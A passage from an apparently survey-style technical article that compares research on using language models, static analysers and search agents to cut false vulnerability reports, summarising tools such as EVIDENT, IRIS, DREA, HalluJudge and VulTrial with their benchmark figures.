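*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) argues against giving the model the final decision, because dismissing a warning means claiming that no execution can trigger the bug, while confirming it takes only one that does. Its system, EVIDENT, uses a model to pick out the relevant code and write a small stand-in for the surrounding program. A precise static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then decides based on the result. A bad stand-in could exclude the input that causes the bug, so EVIDENT limits how the model may set up inputs and checks the stand-in against the data flow that the original scanner reported.

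On 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, EVIDENT removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the 160 false ones, depending on the model, and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. This raised precision from 20% to between 33% and 41%. Systems that let the model decide lost confirmed bugs with every model tested. EVIDENT left many more false reports than GPT-5 did on OpenVuln, but the two results are not directly comparable because the warnings come from different languages and projects.

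If many false warnings have the same cause, correcting the scanner may be simpler. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) revises CodeQL's queries to account for recurring causes and studies whether agents can adapt the changes to individual projects. This could help with cases like the 4,827 warnings about the multimedia project gpac that rested on one misunderstood convention.

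### Labelling sources and sinks

A model can also help before the scan. A scanner finds data flows only between the sources and sinks on its list, and a general list leaves out functions that a project has written for itself. IRIS fills in the list in three steps, as Li, Jiang and colleagues describe:

1. A model goes through the methods that the project defines or imports and labels possible sources and sinks.
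2. IRIS inserts these labels into CodeQL query templates, and CodeQL traces the data flow between them.
3. The model reviews the paths that CodeQL finds and rejects those it considers safe.

The third step gives a model selected context, as ZeroFalse does, but mistakes in the first step can cause false reports. If the model labels a harmless method as a sink, as it did with Java's `Map.put()`, every path from a source to that method looks like a vulnerability.

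Li, Jiang and colleagues compared IRIS with plain CodeQL on 105 known Java vulnerabilities of four types. The totals below add up their results for each type:

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found | Reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 17 | 211 | 8.1% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5.4% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7.4% |

The labels nearly doubled the number of vulnerabilities found with GPT-5.4 and more than doubled it with GPT-4, but precision did not improve. All three precision figures are probably too low because this test counts unmatched reports as false. GPT-5.4 made far fewer reports than GPT-4 and also found fewer vulnerabilities.

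#### Supplying the exact list

The same researchers' experiment with exact lists of each project's memory functions, on 50 known leaks, shows how much a perfect list can help:

| Tool | Leaks found with its own list | Leaks found with the exact list |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |

In one case, Codex and Claude Code searched a file of more than 17,000 lines without recognising `nlmsg_new` as a function that allocates memory, and so missed the leak. Even with the exact list, CodeQL missed 22 leaks, often because its queries treat memory stored in an object's field as another function's responsibility to free.

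The experiment measured only recall, so the effect on false reports is unknown. Identifying which functions release memory should help a tool recognise cleanup code like `destroy_cache`, but identifying more functions that allocate memory also creates more places where the tool could report a leak.

### One codebase, four models, six kinds of context

Galea Curmi and Wilde measured false reports directly in a production program that forwards requests to language models. They ran every combination of model and prompt twice. In each run, simple pattern matching picked out suspicious files, an agent investigated them, and the same model rechecked its findings. Apart from the model, only the investigation prompt varied.

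The minimal prompt contained instructions to review the code for vulnerabilities without running anything, and to skip generated files. The engineered prompt added a severity scale, a table of about 27 kinds of vulnerability and a list of ways to bypass logins. To reduce contextual hallucination, it also included instructions to check whether the program sanitises the input, whether a framework guard protects the code, and whether the data comes only from trusted sources.

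Each of the six context variants added one of the following to the engineered prompt:

- A call graph from CodeQL, with hints about likely sources, sinks and guards.
- A similar graph and hints from another analyser, Trailmark.
- A small part of the Trailmark graph, plus a tool for querying the rest.
- The hints alone.
- Excerpts from documentation and configuration files.
- The Trailmark graph, hints and excerpts together.

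The table gives the average share of false reports, followed by the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Composer-2.5 | GLM-5.1 | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 10.0% (80.0) | 18.4% (72.5) | 13.3% (30.5) | 32.3% (13.0) |
| Engineered | 6.5% (86.5) | 11.2% (91.5) | 28.4% (71.5) | 20.8% (21.0) |
| + CodeQL graph and hints | 5.3% (80.0) | 18.3% (87.0) | 29.4% (42.0) | 32.9% (25.5) |
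| + Trailmark graph and hints | 7.8% (91.0) | 18.8% (73.5) | 15.8% (40.5) | 19.3% (23.0) |
| + Small graph and query tool | 8.1% (77.5) | 14.7% (71.0) | 13.7% (35.0) | 15.8% (17.0) |
| + Hints alone | 8.4% (86.0) | 13.5% (67.0) | 15.7% (35.5) | 27.0% (18.0) |
| + Documents | 6.6% (84.0) | 16.2% (69.0) | 14.8% (31.5) | 17.8% (17.5) |
| + Graph, hints and documents | 9.4% (83.5) | 18.3% (77.5) | 20.0% (32.0) | 25.4% (22.5) |

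The study mainly compares a minimal prompt with an engineered prompt that includes CodeQL context, so both the instructions and the context differ. With the engineered prompt, GPT-5.5's share of false reports roughly halved, GLM-5.1's more than doubled, and the other two models' shares barely changed.

The engineered prompt alone accounts for most of GPT-5.5's improvement and nearly all of GLM-5.1's deterioration. For Composer-2.5 and Gemma, the engineered prompt cut the share of false reports by more than a third, but adding the CodeQL context cancelled that reduction. No kind of context lowered the share for all four models compared with the engineered prompt alone.

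#### What the percentages count

Galea Curmi and Wilde count a report as false if reviewers rejected it, if it remained uncertain, or if something blocked the attempt at a proof of concept. Some of these reports may describe real vulnerabilities. They calculate the share of false reports after the model has discarded some of its own findings, so it partly reflects how strictly each model filters them.

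Some confirmed vulnerabilities may be harmless in practice, because a network rule or an earlier login check can protect the running program without appearing in its source code. The engineered prompt told models not to rely on protections such as firewalls, because they are easy to misconfigure.

Random variation between runs is large compared with many of the differences. GPT-5.5 confirmed 88 and 72 vulnerabilities in its two runs with the minimal prompt, and 78 and 82 with CodeQL context, which is ten fewer in the first run and ten more in the second. GLM-5.1 with CodeQL context found 29 in one run and 55 in the other. The false-report rates are averages over the same two runs, and for GPT-5.5 the difference between 6.5% and 5.3% is only one or two reports per run.

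#### A call graph is not a slice

The experiment is also a weak test of slicing because, to save computation, the CodeQL version traced data only within individual functions and relied on the call graph to connect them. One typical batch contained about 10,700 calls but only a handful of data flows. A list of calls shows the model that `orders_page` calls `find_orders`, but not that the argument passes through `int`, which a slice would show.

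A separate problem was that not every model used the query tool. GPT-5.5 used it in every batch of files where it was available, but Gemma used it in only three of 32 batches in each run. Looking things up in the graph therefore can't have done much to lower Gemma's share of false reports in that variant.

A smaller follow-up tested the CodeQL context on 21 C and C++ files, each with a known vulnerability. Each of the four models found one or two more vulnerabilities than before. The test measured only recall, so it is unknown whether false reports also increased.

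### Gaps in the graph

A slice can include only code that the analyser has managed to connect. LLM4FPM failed to dismiss six false warnings on real projects, and Chen and colleagues traced all of them to gaps in this analysis. Four involved C code with many build conditions, which Joern could not parse properly, so the slicer fell back on the whole function. In the fifth, OpenSSL called a function through a pointer, and the slicer did not identify that function. In the sixth, the analyser failed to work out whether a call changed a variable.

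*Dynamic dispatch* causes similar trouble in other languages. When a program calls `db.execute`, the code that runs depends on what kind of object `db` is at runtime. An analyser can include every possibility, which makes the slice longer, or leave some out and risk missing the one that runs. Web frameworks often look up page functions in a table of URLs, so a call graph may show no caller for `orders_page`, as if the page were unused.

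Different analysers can therefore give a model quite different facts about the same program. In a comparison by Galea Curmi and Wilde, Trailmark supplied 280 distinct facts about the code and CodeQL supplied 702, but only 214 were in both sets. A slice doesn't show the model that a caller is missing, so it would help if slicers marked the calls they failed to resolve.

The analyser may also find the right function but misclassify what it does. If it has no rule for a project's own sanitiser, the warning remains, and the model has to recognise the sanitiser from its code. The opposite mistake is to treat a function as a safeguard when it isn't one. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe Java's `URLDecoder.decode` as a potential mitigation in an SQL injection example, although decoding text does not prevent injection.

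### When the model trusts the analyser

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond when an analyser's notes are wrong. They gave 11 model configurations vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions, with notes about which operations had a check protecting them. Some notes were true. Others were *false assurances*, which claimed that a missing check existed, or *false alarms*, which claimed that an existing check was missing. The models could have identified every false note by reading the function.

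False alarms made none of the 11 configurations significantly less accurate on patched functions, and made some more accurate. The model deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of patched functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms about the same operations. The false alarms apparently prompted it to look for the check, which it then found.

False assurances led models to miss vulnerabilities. Deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. When Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven new models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points.

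The main reason seems to be that models don't check reassuring notes. Deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but as few as 28% of the false assurances. When asked to verify each claim in a separate step, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Adding those results to the prompt raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model, qwen-plus, gained six points, which could be chance. However, deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns during verification.

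True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two configurations that received the full set. They mostly repeated information already in the function's code, whereas LLM4FPM's largest gain came from code in other files. But notes about other files are harder to check. If an analyser wrongly reports that every caller of `load_invoice` checks the number, the model can't verify that claim unless the prompt includes those callers.

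## Letting an agent search the repository

An *agent* can check notes about other files by reading the files itself, which a model that receives only the notes can't do. The agent has tools to list files, search their text and open them, and it decides what to look at next.

### The search loop

Most agents follow a pattern known as ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting": they reason about what they know, use a tool, read the result and repeat. In a security review of a diff, the loop goes like this:

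1. The agent reads the diff and picks out an operation that could do harm.
2. It forms a suspicion, such as that untrusted text reaches this operation.
3. It searches for code that could settle the matter, such as callers, definitions or configuration.
4. It opens what it finds and revises the suspicion.
5. It returns to step 3, or stops and gives a verdict.

Suppose a pull request adds `load_invoice` to the billing website, and the agent suspects SQL injection. It searches the project for `load_invoice` and `request.args`. Search tools usually print only the matching lines, so apart from the new function itself, the agent sees this:

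```
pages.py:41:    invoice_id = request.args["id"]
pages.py:44:    return render(load_invoice(db, invoice_id))
```

These lines seem to complete the path from a visitor to the database. If the agent stops here, it will report SQL injection and cite a real source, caller and sink. These citations from the incomplete search make the false report more convincing, but it is still a contextual hallucination, because the agent never opened lines 42 and 43 and assumed that they don't check the number.

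If the agent instead opens all of `invoice_page`, it finds the `isdigit()` check between the two lines. Its search for `load_invoice` showed no other callers, so it can drop the suspicion.

Deciding when to stop is difficult because the agent can judge a function safe only after ruling out every caller. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) requires a "vulnerable" verdict to describe a plausible path from an attacker's input to the dangerous operation, and a "benign" verdict to explain what guards that operation. The agent stops when it considers the evidence sufficient or runs out of budget. These rules might not prevent the false report above, since the two lines already look like a plausible path.

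Some prompts also let the agent finish without reporting any file as vulnerable. The prompt in *Antares* (2026), which presents models for locating vulnerable files, allows 15 terminal calls and tells the agent to submit only files it has evidence for, or none.

### Agents and plain models on JitVul

Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, built a paired test called JitVul from 879 known vulnerabilities, mostly in C. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its fixed version, along with the repository as it stood at each point. The researchers compared three setups:

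- The model receives the function alone.
- It also receives a fixed selection of callers and callees, chosen by textual similarity.
- It works as an agent with three tools, which list a function's callers, list its callees and fetch a definition.

The table shows GPT-4o's results with a basic prompt and with a prompt that also asked it to reason step by step. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the fixed one.

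| Setup | F1, basic | Pairwise accuracy, basic | F1, step by step | Pairwise accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 65.96% | 1.02% | 62.22% | 15.02% |
| Fixed callers and callees | 63.30% | 1.03% | 62.60% | 18.66% |
| Agent | 57.77% | 17.63% | 58.07% | 19.13% |

The agent has the lowest F1 score but the highest pairwise accuracy. F1 is misleading here because a model can score well by flagging everything. Half the functions are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 score of 66.7%, yet it would get no pairs right. GPT-4o with the basic prompt and no tools did almost exactly this. The agent flagged fewer functions, which lowered its recall but let it get some pairs right.

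The agent still wasn't good at telling the vulnerable and fixed versions apart. Yildiz and colleagues report that precision was around 50% for every method. At exactly 50%, a model flags as many fixed functions as vulnerable ones, so it gets as many pairs backwards as it gets right. With GPT-4o, no setup got 25% of pairs right, which is what random guessing would achieve. The agent made fewer false reports than the plain model, but mainly because it made fewer reports overall.

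The agent's advantage over a fixed selection of context also nearly disappeared when GPT-4o reasoned step by step. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, did much worse as an agent. With the step-by-step prompt, it got 52.16% of pairs right when given fixed callers and callees but only 16.81% as an agent. Its replies often broke the required format, and the system then tended to default to "benign".

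In one of the paper's examples (CVE-2019-15164), the vulnerable version of a function opens a capture device named in a network message without checking whether the name is a URL. Plain GPT-4o reported a buffer overflow in both this version and the fixed one. As an agent, it looked up the caller, `daemon_serviceloop`, and gave the right verdict on both. But the URL check it cited for the fixed version was in the function itself, so reading the caller may not be why it got that version right. For the vulnerable version, it named only a general weakness in input validation.

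### False alarms with newer models

DREA provides a more recent comparison. Its planner identifies possible vulnerabilities and makes the final decision, while a smaller model searches the repository and returns excerpts and findings. Sun and Meng tested it on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their patched versions. The precision figures below are calculated from the published rates.

| Planner and setup | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 100) | Patched functions flagged (of 100) | Precision |
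|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, function alone | 42 | 25 | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.2, DREA | 53 | 28 | 65.4% |
| GLM-4.7, function alone | 54 | 43 | 55.7% |
| GLM-4.7, DREA | 59 | 38 | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, function alone | 39 | 32 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, whole file | 57 | 41 | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, single agent | 73 | 64 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA | 80 | 45 | 64.0% |

Searching with DREA raised precision for all three models, mostly because the models found more real vulnerabilities. Only GLM-4.7 made fewer false reports. As in other tests on patched code, some of the reports counted as false may describe other real flaws.

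The single agent had the same search tools as DREA but did everything itself, and it flagged twice as many patched functions as vulnerable as DeepSeek-V3.2 did without tools. Sun and Meng suspect that the agent was overloaded with code, since it processed about 442,000 tokens per function, compared with 88,000 for DREA's planner. They acknowledge that DREA also uses a second model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra text.

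An agent that searches the repository can dismiss a false warning when the fact that disproves it is in a file that a plain model would not receive. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), SWE-agent dismissed a warning about weak cryptography after finding and reading the relevant configuration files.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) also included patched code, but didn't point the agent to a function. The agent received a weakness type and a whole repository, could run up to 15 terminal commands, and had to name the vulnerable files or report none. Across 500 vulnerabilities, the best system had an F1 score of only 0.229 for naming the right files. Some systems that were good at finding vulnerable files still reported files after the fix. On patched code, the benchmark counts an agent as correct if it runs out of commands without answering, so a low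 rate of false reports could partly reflect unfinished searches.

### Code opened and code cited

An agent's log shows which code it opened, which helps to separate a failed search from a failure to use what the search found. Yikun Li, Jinfeng Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VulContextBench*, compared the code that agents opened with the code they cited as evidence. (This is a different team from the Li, Jiang and colleagues who tested 11 tools on whole projects.)

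The researchers started with 307 commits suspected of introducing known vulnerabilities and checked the history of each. They kept the 111 that had introduced a real vulnerability an attacker could already reach at that point. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then used the CVE description and the fix to propose which code was needed to recognise each vulnerability. A human annotator reviewed the proposals and settled on 464 blocks of code, typically whole functions or type definitions.

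To test whether these blocks were sufficient, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the diff with and without them. It identified the vulnerability in 27.0% of samples from the diff alone and in 75.1% with the annotated blocks added. GPT-5.5 had no access to the repository in this test, so the results show that the right context helps but not whether an agent can find it.

Seven models then searched for the context themselves, starting with only the diff and the repository. The table gives the share of annotated lines that each model opened and cited, and the share of its cited code that was in the annotated blocks.

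| Model | Annotated code opened | Annotated code cited | Cited code that was annotated | Commits judged vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 36.2% | 47.7% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 33.6% | 53.1% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 35.5% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7% | 32.3% | 51.4% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4% | 13.6% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.3% | 12.9% | 35.0% | 46.9% |
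| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.1% | 8.9% | 27.8% | 17.1% |

Every model opened most of the annotated code but cited far less of it. Opening more code did not reliably lead to better verdicts. Kimi K3 opened the most but recognised 55.5% of the vulnerable commits, while GPT-5.5 opened the least and recognised 76.6%.

Part of the gap between opening and citing may come from how the benchmark measures citations. The annotated blocks average about 29 lines, so an agent that cites only the five lines that matter in a long function loses most of the credit. The gap is narrower when only the lines that the later fix changed are counted. GPT-5.5 opened 76.8% of those lines and cited 50.3%. Counting whole files hides the problem almost entirely, since GPT-5.5 cited 80.3% of the annotated files.

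The models were worst at citing supporting declarations, which are definitions, rules or settings elsewhere that the changed code depends on. On average, they cited and correctly labelled 40.8% of the code that introduced the vulnerability, 22.7% of the code that makes it reachable for an attacker, 16.6% of the sinks and 11.5% of the supporting declarations. Even ignoring the labels, they cited only 23.7% of the supporting declarations. This matters for false reports too, because the fact that rules out a vulnerability is often in a supporting declaration, such as the definition of `erealloc`.

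But every commit in VulContextBench is vulnerable, so the benchmark does not measure false reports, and the last column of the table is recall. A block that a model did not cite may also have influenced its verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 13.6% of the annotated code but recognised 74.8% of the vulnerable commits.

A report is harder to check when its citations are incomplete or its locations are imprecise. If an agent claims that no caller validates an invoice number but cites no callers, a developer has to repeat the search to check the claim. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a study based on a benchmark from the security company Snyk, OpenAI's Codex Security named the right file for 80 of 108 vulnerabilities but came within two lines of the dangerous operation for only 34.

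### Large files, unfamiliar names and wrong diagnoses

Agents usually search by text, which works only if they can guess the names a project uses. In the study of whole projects, Li, Jiang and colleagues attributed 40 of the 44 C and C++ vulnerabilities that Codex missed, and 40 of the 45 that Claude Code missed, to project functions that the agent did not recognise or relevant calls that it never examined. A typical example is the overlooked allocation function `nlmsg_new`, whose name doesn't match a text search for "alloc".

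The same weakness could cause false reports. An agent checking `create_cache` for a leak might search for "free" and miss the cleanup code, which uses the names `destroy_cache` and `kmem_cache_destroy`. A prebuilt call graph would avoid this dependence on names, as long as it includes the relevant calls.

The vulnerabilities that Codex and Claude Code missed tended to be in larger files than the ones they found. IRIS and INFERROI were largely unaffected by file size, probably because conventional program analysis condenses the code before the model judges it. Large files may also contain vulnerabilities that are harder to find, so size may not be the only cause.

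An agent may find the right code and still misread it. In the image program ImageMagick, Claude Code dismissed a real memory leak because the function releases the memory near its end. Claude Code overlooked an earlier `return` that skips the release.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, found that even the newest models often give wrong diagnoses. They gave agents the repositories and 265 real code changes involving known vulnerabilities, from projects including Firefox and OpenSSL. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. In 68% of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the vulnerability but described a different problem.

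One of these changes, to the download tool curl (CVE-2026-3805), left a pointer to memory that the program frees when a connection closes. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT models described a logic error. Agents' recall also fell from about seven in ten when a flaw's root cause was in one file to less than four in ten when it involved five or more.

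An agent that gives a wrong diagnosis has missed the vulnerability, but its report may be either false or a description of another real flaw. Yang and colleagues did not check which, and they warn that their results measure neither false-positive rates nor precision. They also ran the agents again after each vulnerability had been repaired, and no report correctly described the original flaw and claimed it was still present. But Grok 4.6 made only 4% fewer reports on the repaired changes, and nobody knows how many of those reports were true.

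### Tool calls and cost per report

The logs from the study of whole projects show how much the agents searched for each report. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that Codex had a lower false discovery rate than Claude Code partly because it put more effort into each report. On C and C++, the rate was 9% for Codex and 74% for Claude Code. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their published averages and counts of true reports.

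| Across 24 projects | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,415 | 2,702 |
| Reports | 44 | 131 |
| True reports | 35 | 28 |
| Tool calls per report | 32.16 | 20.63 |
| Cost per report | $2.93 | $1.77 |
| Minutes per report | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Cost per true report | about $3.70 | about $8.30 |
| Minutes per true report | about 10 | about 11 |

However, Claude Code made almost twice as many tool calls as Codex on the same projects. It made fewer calls per report only because it made three times as many reports. With the same searching but only 44 reports, it would have made 61 calls per report, well above Codex's ratio. The difference may therefore lie in how much evidence each agent requires before reporting. The researchers' reading of the logs supports this, as they found that Claude Code often reported suspicious code before fully checking the data flow.

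The comparison is also only a correlation across two products, which differ in their models, built-in instructions and tools. Any of these differences could affect false reports.

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the software an agent runs in can change how well the same model performs. Agents received a description of a vulnerability and had to find where an attack enters the program and where it does harm. On 31 hard cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in seven when it ran in OpenHands and three when it ran in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 did better in Claude Code, with four successes compared with two in OpenHands. These numbers are small, and the test measures recall rather than false reports.

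Within a single system, there is little evidence that more searching prevents errors. With DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA averaged 10.0 tool calls both on the patched functions it cleared and on those it wrongly flagged. But agents may search longer on difficult cases, which could hide any benefit. Measuring the effect would require running the same agent on the same code with different limits on tool calls and counting the false reports.

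More expensive searches don't necessarily find more vulnerabilities either. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an estimated $0.44 and took 1.4 minutes per change, with a recall of 74.0%. Grok 4.6 cost $3.20 and took 12.6 minutes, with a recall of 78.1%. The difference in recall was not statistically significant.

These costs exclude the time developers spend on false reports. If dismissing one takes ten minutes, the nine from Codex would take an hour and a half and the 103 from Claude Code about 17 hours.

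## Checking each report with a second model pass or several agents

A developer can dismiss a false report by comparing it with the code, and a model can try to do the same before the report reaches anyone. Researchers have tried several designs:

- The model that wrote the report reviews it again in a new session.
- A different model judges the report.
- Several agents argue for and against the report until they agree or a final agent decides.
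- A checker writes down what would have to be true for the report to be correct, then tests each condition against the code.
- A program compares the reported operation with similar operations in the same project.

### How much a check can raise precision

The imaginary repository with 10,000 functions and 20 vulnerabilities produced 16 true reports and 499 false ones. Suppose a check keeps 90% of the true reports and rejects 80% of the false ones, and further checks do equally well on whatever remains:

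| | True reports | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 499 | 3.1% | 80% |
| One check | 14.4 | 99.8 | 12.6% | 72% |
| Two checks | 13.0 | 20.0 | 39.4% | 65% |
| Three checks | 11.7 | 4.0 | 74.5% | 58% |

One check of this quality still leaves about seven false reports for every true one. A check that keeps a share *a* of the true reports and a share *b* of the false ones multiplies the ratio of true to false reports by *a*/*b*, which is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 here. If *a* and *b* are equal, the check shortens the list without changing that ratio.

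The rows for two and three checks assume that the checkers' errors are independent, so a false report that passes the first check still has an 80% chance of failing the second. That is unrealistic if both checkers receive the same code. Suppose 399 of the false reports contradict something in the reviewed function, and the other 100 make a wrong claim about a caller. The first checker rejects the 399 and keeps the 100. A second checker with the same input has no grounds for rejecting those 100. If it discards one in ten of the remaining true reports, precision falls from 12.6% to 11.5%.

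A better checker would not help with those 100 because, as with `find_orders`, the function looks the same whether or not its callers make it safe. Using another company's model or a more sceptical prompt does not change that. A second model can still correct other mistakes, such as an overlooked line, because different models overlook different things.

### When a model reviews its own reports

Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own reports on the production program they scanned, in a separate session with access to the source code. They report prompting the model to read the whole file and the relevant imports, trace the data from where it enters the program, and construct a concrete attack. To reject a report as false, the model had to name the specific protection that prevents the attack.

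The researchers later reviewed 1,232 reports that 12 of the models had rejected. They found that 680 described real defects, 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain, so more than half of the rejections were wrong. The models lost a smaller share of the defects themselves, because they often rejected one report of a defect but kept another. After the researchers removed duplicates, the models had kept 3,979 valid findings and lost 455, or about 10%. These totals count a defect once for each run that found it, and they include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. The later review relied on a model from a different family and on attempts to reproduce the defects, so it may also contain errors.

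The number of false reports the self-check caught is less clear. Based on the published false-report rates, the same 12 models kept roughly 700 findings that were false or that reviewers could not confirm. On that estimate, the self-check removed at most about 44% of the false findings, raised precision from about 78% to 85%, and had an *a*/*b* ratio of about 1.6, far below the 4.5 in the example.

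The models differed greatly in how strict they were:

| Model | Reports dropped | Real defects among them | False reports among them | Valid findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 3 | 98.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Inkling | 98 | 34 | 64 | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 254 | 189 | 62 | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 209 | 86 | 122 | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 100 | 66 | 33 | 77.4% |

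The dropped reports in this table include a few for which the model gave no verdict. Among the 24 models compared using the engineered prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had the lowest rate of false security reports, at 5.5%, but it discarded more than a fifth of its valid findings to reach that rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rate, 5.9%, and discarded less than 2% of its valid findings. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a low false-report rate after self-checking unless they also know how many findings it discarded.

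A wrong rejection can itself be a contextual hallucination. For example, a checker might dismiss an SQL injection report because "the framework escapes this value" when it does not. The prompt told models not to invent validation that is not in the code, but the published counts don't show how many of the 680 wrong rejections relied on invented validation.

### When a different model judges the report

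HalluJudge, the system that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested at Atlassian, uses one model to judge review comments that other models wrote. The judge receives the comment and the diff, and scores the comment from 0 (the diff supports every claim) to 4 (the diff supports none of them or contradicts them). Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared four prompts:

- The direct prompt defines the scores and asks for one.
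- The few-shot prompt adds five scored examples.
- The multi-step prompt sets out a fixed procedure, such as finding the lines behind each claim and looking for conflicts.
- The tree-of-thoughts prompt asks for four lines of reasoning before a verdict. The judge assumes that the comment fits the diff and looks for support, then assumes the opposite, then matches each claim to lines of code, and finally considers whether the comment relies on anything outside the diff.

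Gemini 3 with the tree-of-thoughts prompt had the highest F1 score, 0.85, on the 143 comments human annotators had labelled. The direct prompt reached 0.82 and cost less than a cent per comment. GPT-5.1 did worse with every prompt, scoring between 0.67 and 0.76.

Averaging the scores from all four prompts gave an F1 of 0.81 with Gemini 3 and 0.73 with GPT-5.1, both lower than with the tree-of-thoughts prompt alone. The same model apparently makes mostly the same errors when it judges a diff four times, so combining the judgements adds little.

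HalluJudge works well when the diff refutes the comment. In one example, a comment recommends calling `isPresent()` on the result of `getHeader`, which would make sense if `getHeader` returned Java's `Optional` type. But the diff calls `.length()` on the same result, and `Optional` has no such method, so the result must be a string and the advice is wrong. The judge reached this conclusion with both the direct and tree-of-thoughts prompts.

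HalluJudge should mark claims about unseen code as unsupported, whether they are true or false. For example, given a diff that adds `find_orders`, it should mark the claim "the web page passes this value unchecked" as unsupported. A team that deleted every unsupported comment would therefore remove correct reports that depend on a caller along with contextual hallucinations. In the sample by Risse and colleagues, all 151 real vulnerabilities depended on something outside the function, so this policy could discard many real findings. An "unsupported" score is more useful for deciding when to fetch the caller.

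The researchers also compared HalluJudge's judgments with the reactions of Atlassian's developers to 557 comments, and describe the two as well aligned. But developers gave a thumbs-up to 370 of the comments (66%), and the share was only slightly higher among those HalluJudge accepted, at 67% to 72% depending on the model and prompt. With Gemini 3 and the tree-of-thoughts prompt, HalluJudge would have withheld about 200 comments, about 130 of which developers had approved. Developers may like a comment for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, so these results don't contradict the annotated test, but they give little evidence that the filter would have improved the comments developers read.

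### Courtrooms and debates

*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) describes VulTrial, a system modelled on a court. A "security researcher" agent lists possible vulnerabilities in a function. A "code author" agent refutes each one or proposes a fix. A "moderator" summarises both sides, and a "review board" decides whether each vulnerability is valid, how severe it is and what to do about it. VulTrial flags the function only if the board finds at least one vulnerability that is valid, is highly severe and needs immediate repair.

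All four agents work from the same single function. The agent playing the "code author" did not write it and has no information about its callers, so its defence that "callers always validate this" is no better supported than the accusation. The debate can therefore replace one invented fact with another.

*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes ReasonVul, a system whose three agents use different methods and different models. One agent checks the code against a published set of secure coding rules, another compares it with a similar past vulnerability and its fix, and the third takes an attacker's perspective and works backwards from a possible attack. If they disagree, they read one another's reasoning and answer again, for up to two rounds. If they still disagree, ReasonVul calls the function safe. This rule favours avoiding false reports over catching more vulnerabilities.

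The paper compared ReasonVul with VulTrial and with GPTLens, an earlier system in which a critic scores an auditor's reports, on 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul:

| System | Pairs with both versions right | Vulnerable versions flagged | Patched versions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTLens | 13.6% | 78.2% | 74.7% | 51.2% |
| VulTrial | 22.1% | 57.5% | 47.1% | 55.0% |
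| ReasonVul | 40.0% | 79.8% | 40.2% | 66.5% |

Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Only ReasonVul beats that, and it still flags two in five patched functions as vulnerable. Its advantage may come from the debate, the mix of models, the coding rules and past examples, or all of these.

#### Against a single model

Widyasari and colleagues found that VulTrial with GPT-4o judged about twice as many pairs correctly as GPT-4o alone. *VulAgent*, a later paper by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025, a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built CTX-Coder), reports 18.6% for VulTrial and 9.2% for GPT-4o alone. However, VulTrial also made more false reports in that comparison. It flagged 52.6% of patched functions, while GPT-4o alone flagged 30.8%, so a developer who cares mainly about false reports would have been better off using GPT-4o alone.

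VulTrial also uses at least four model calls where the baseline uses one. Widyasari and colleagues also ran it on the cheaper GPT-3.5, and this version judged about 70% more pairs correctly than a single GPT-4o, at a lower total cost. That is a good reason to spend the money on several cheap calls, but it does not show that the debate between agents helped. GPT-3.5 might have improved as much by answering four times independently and taking a vote.

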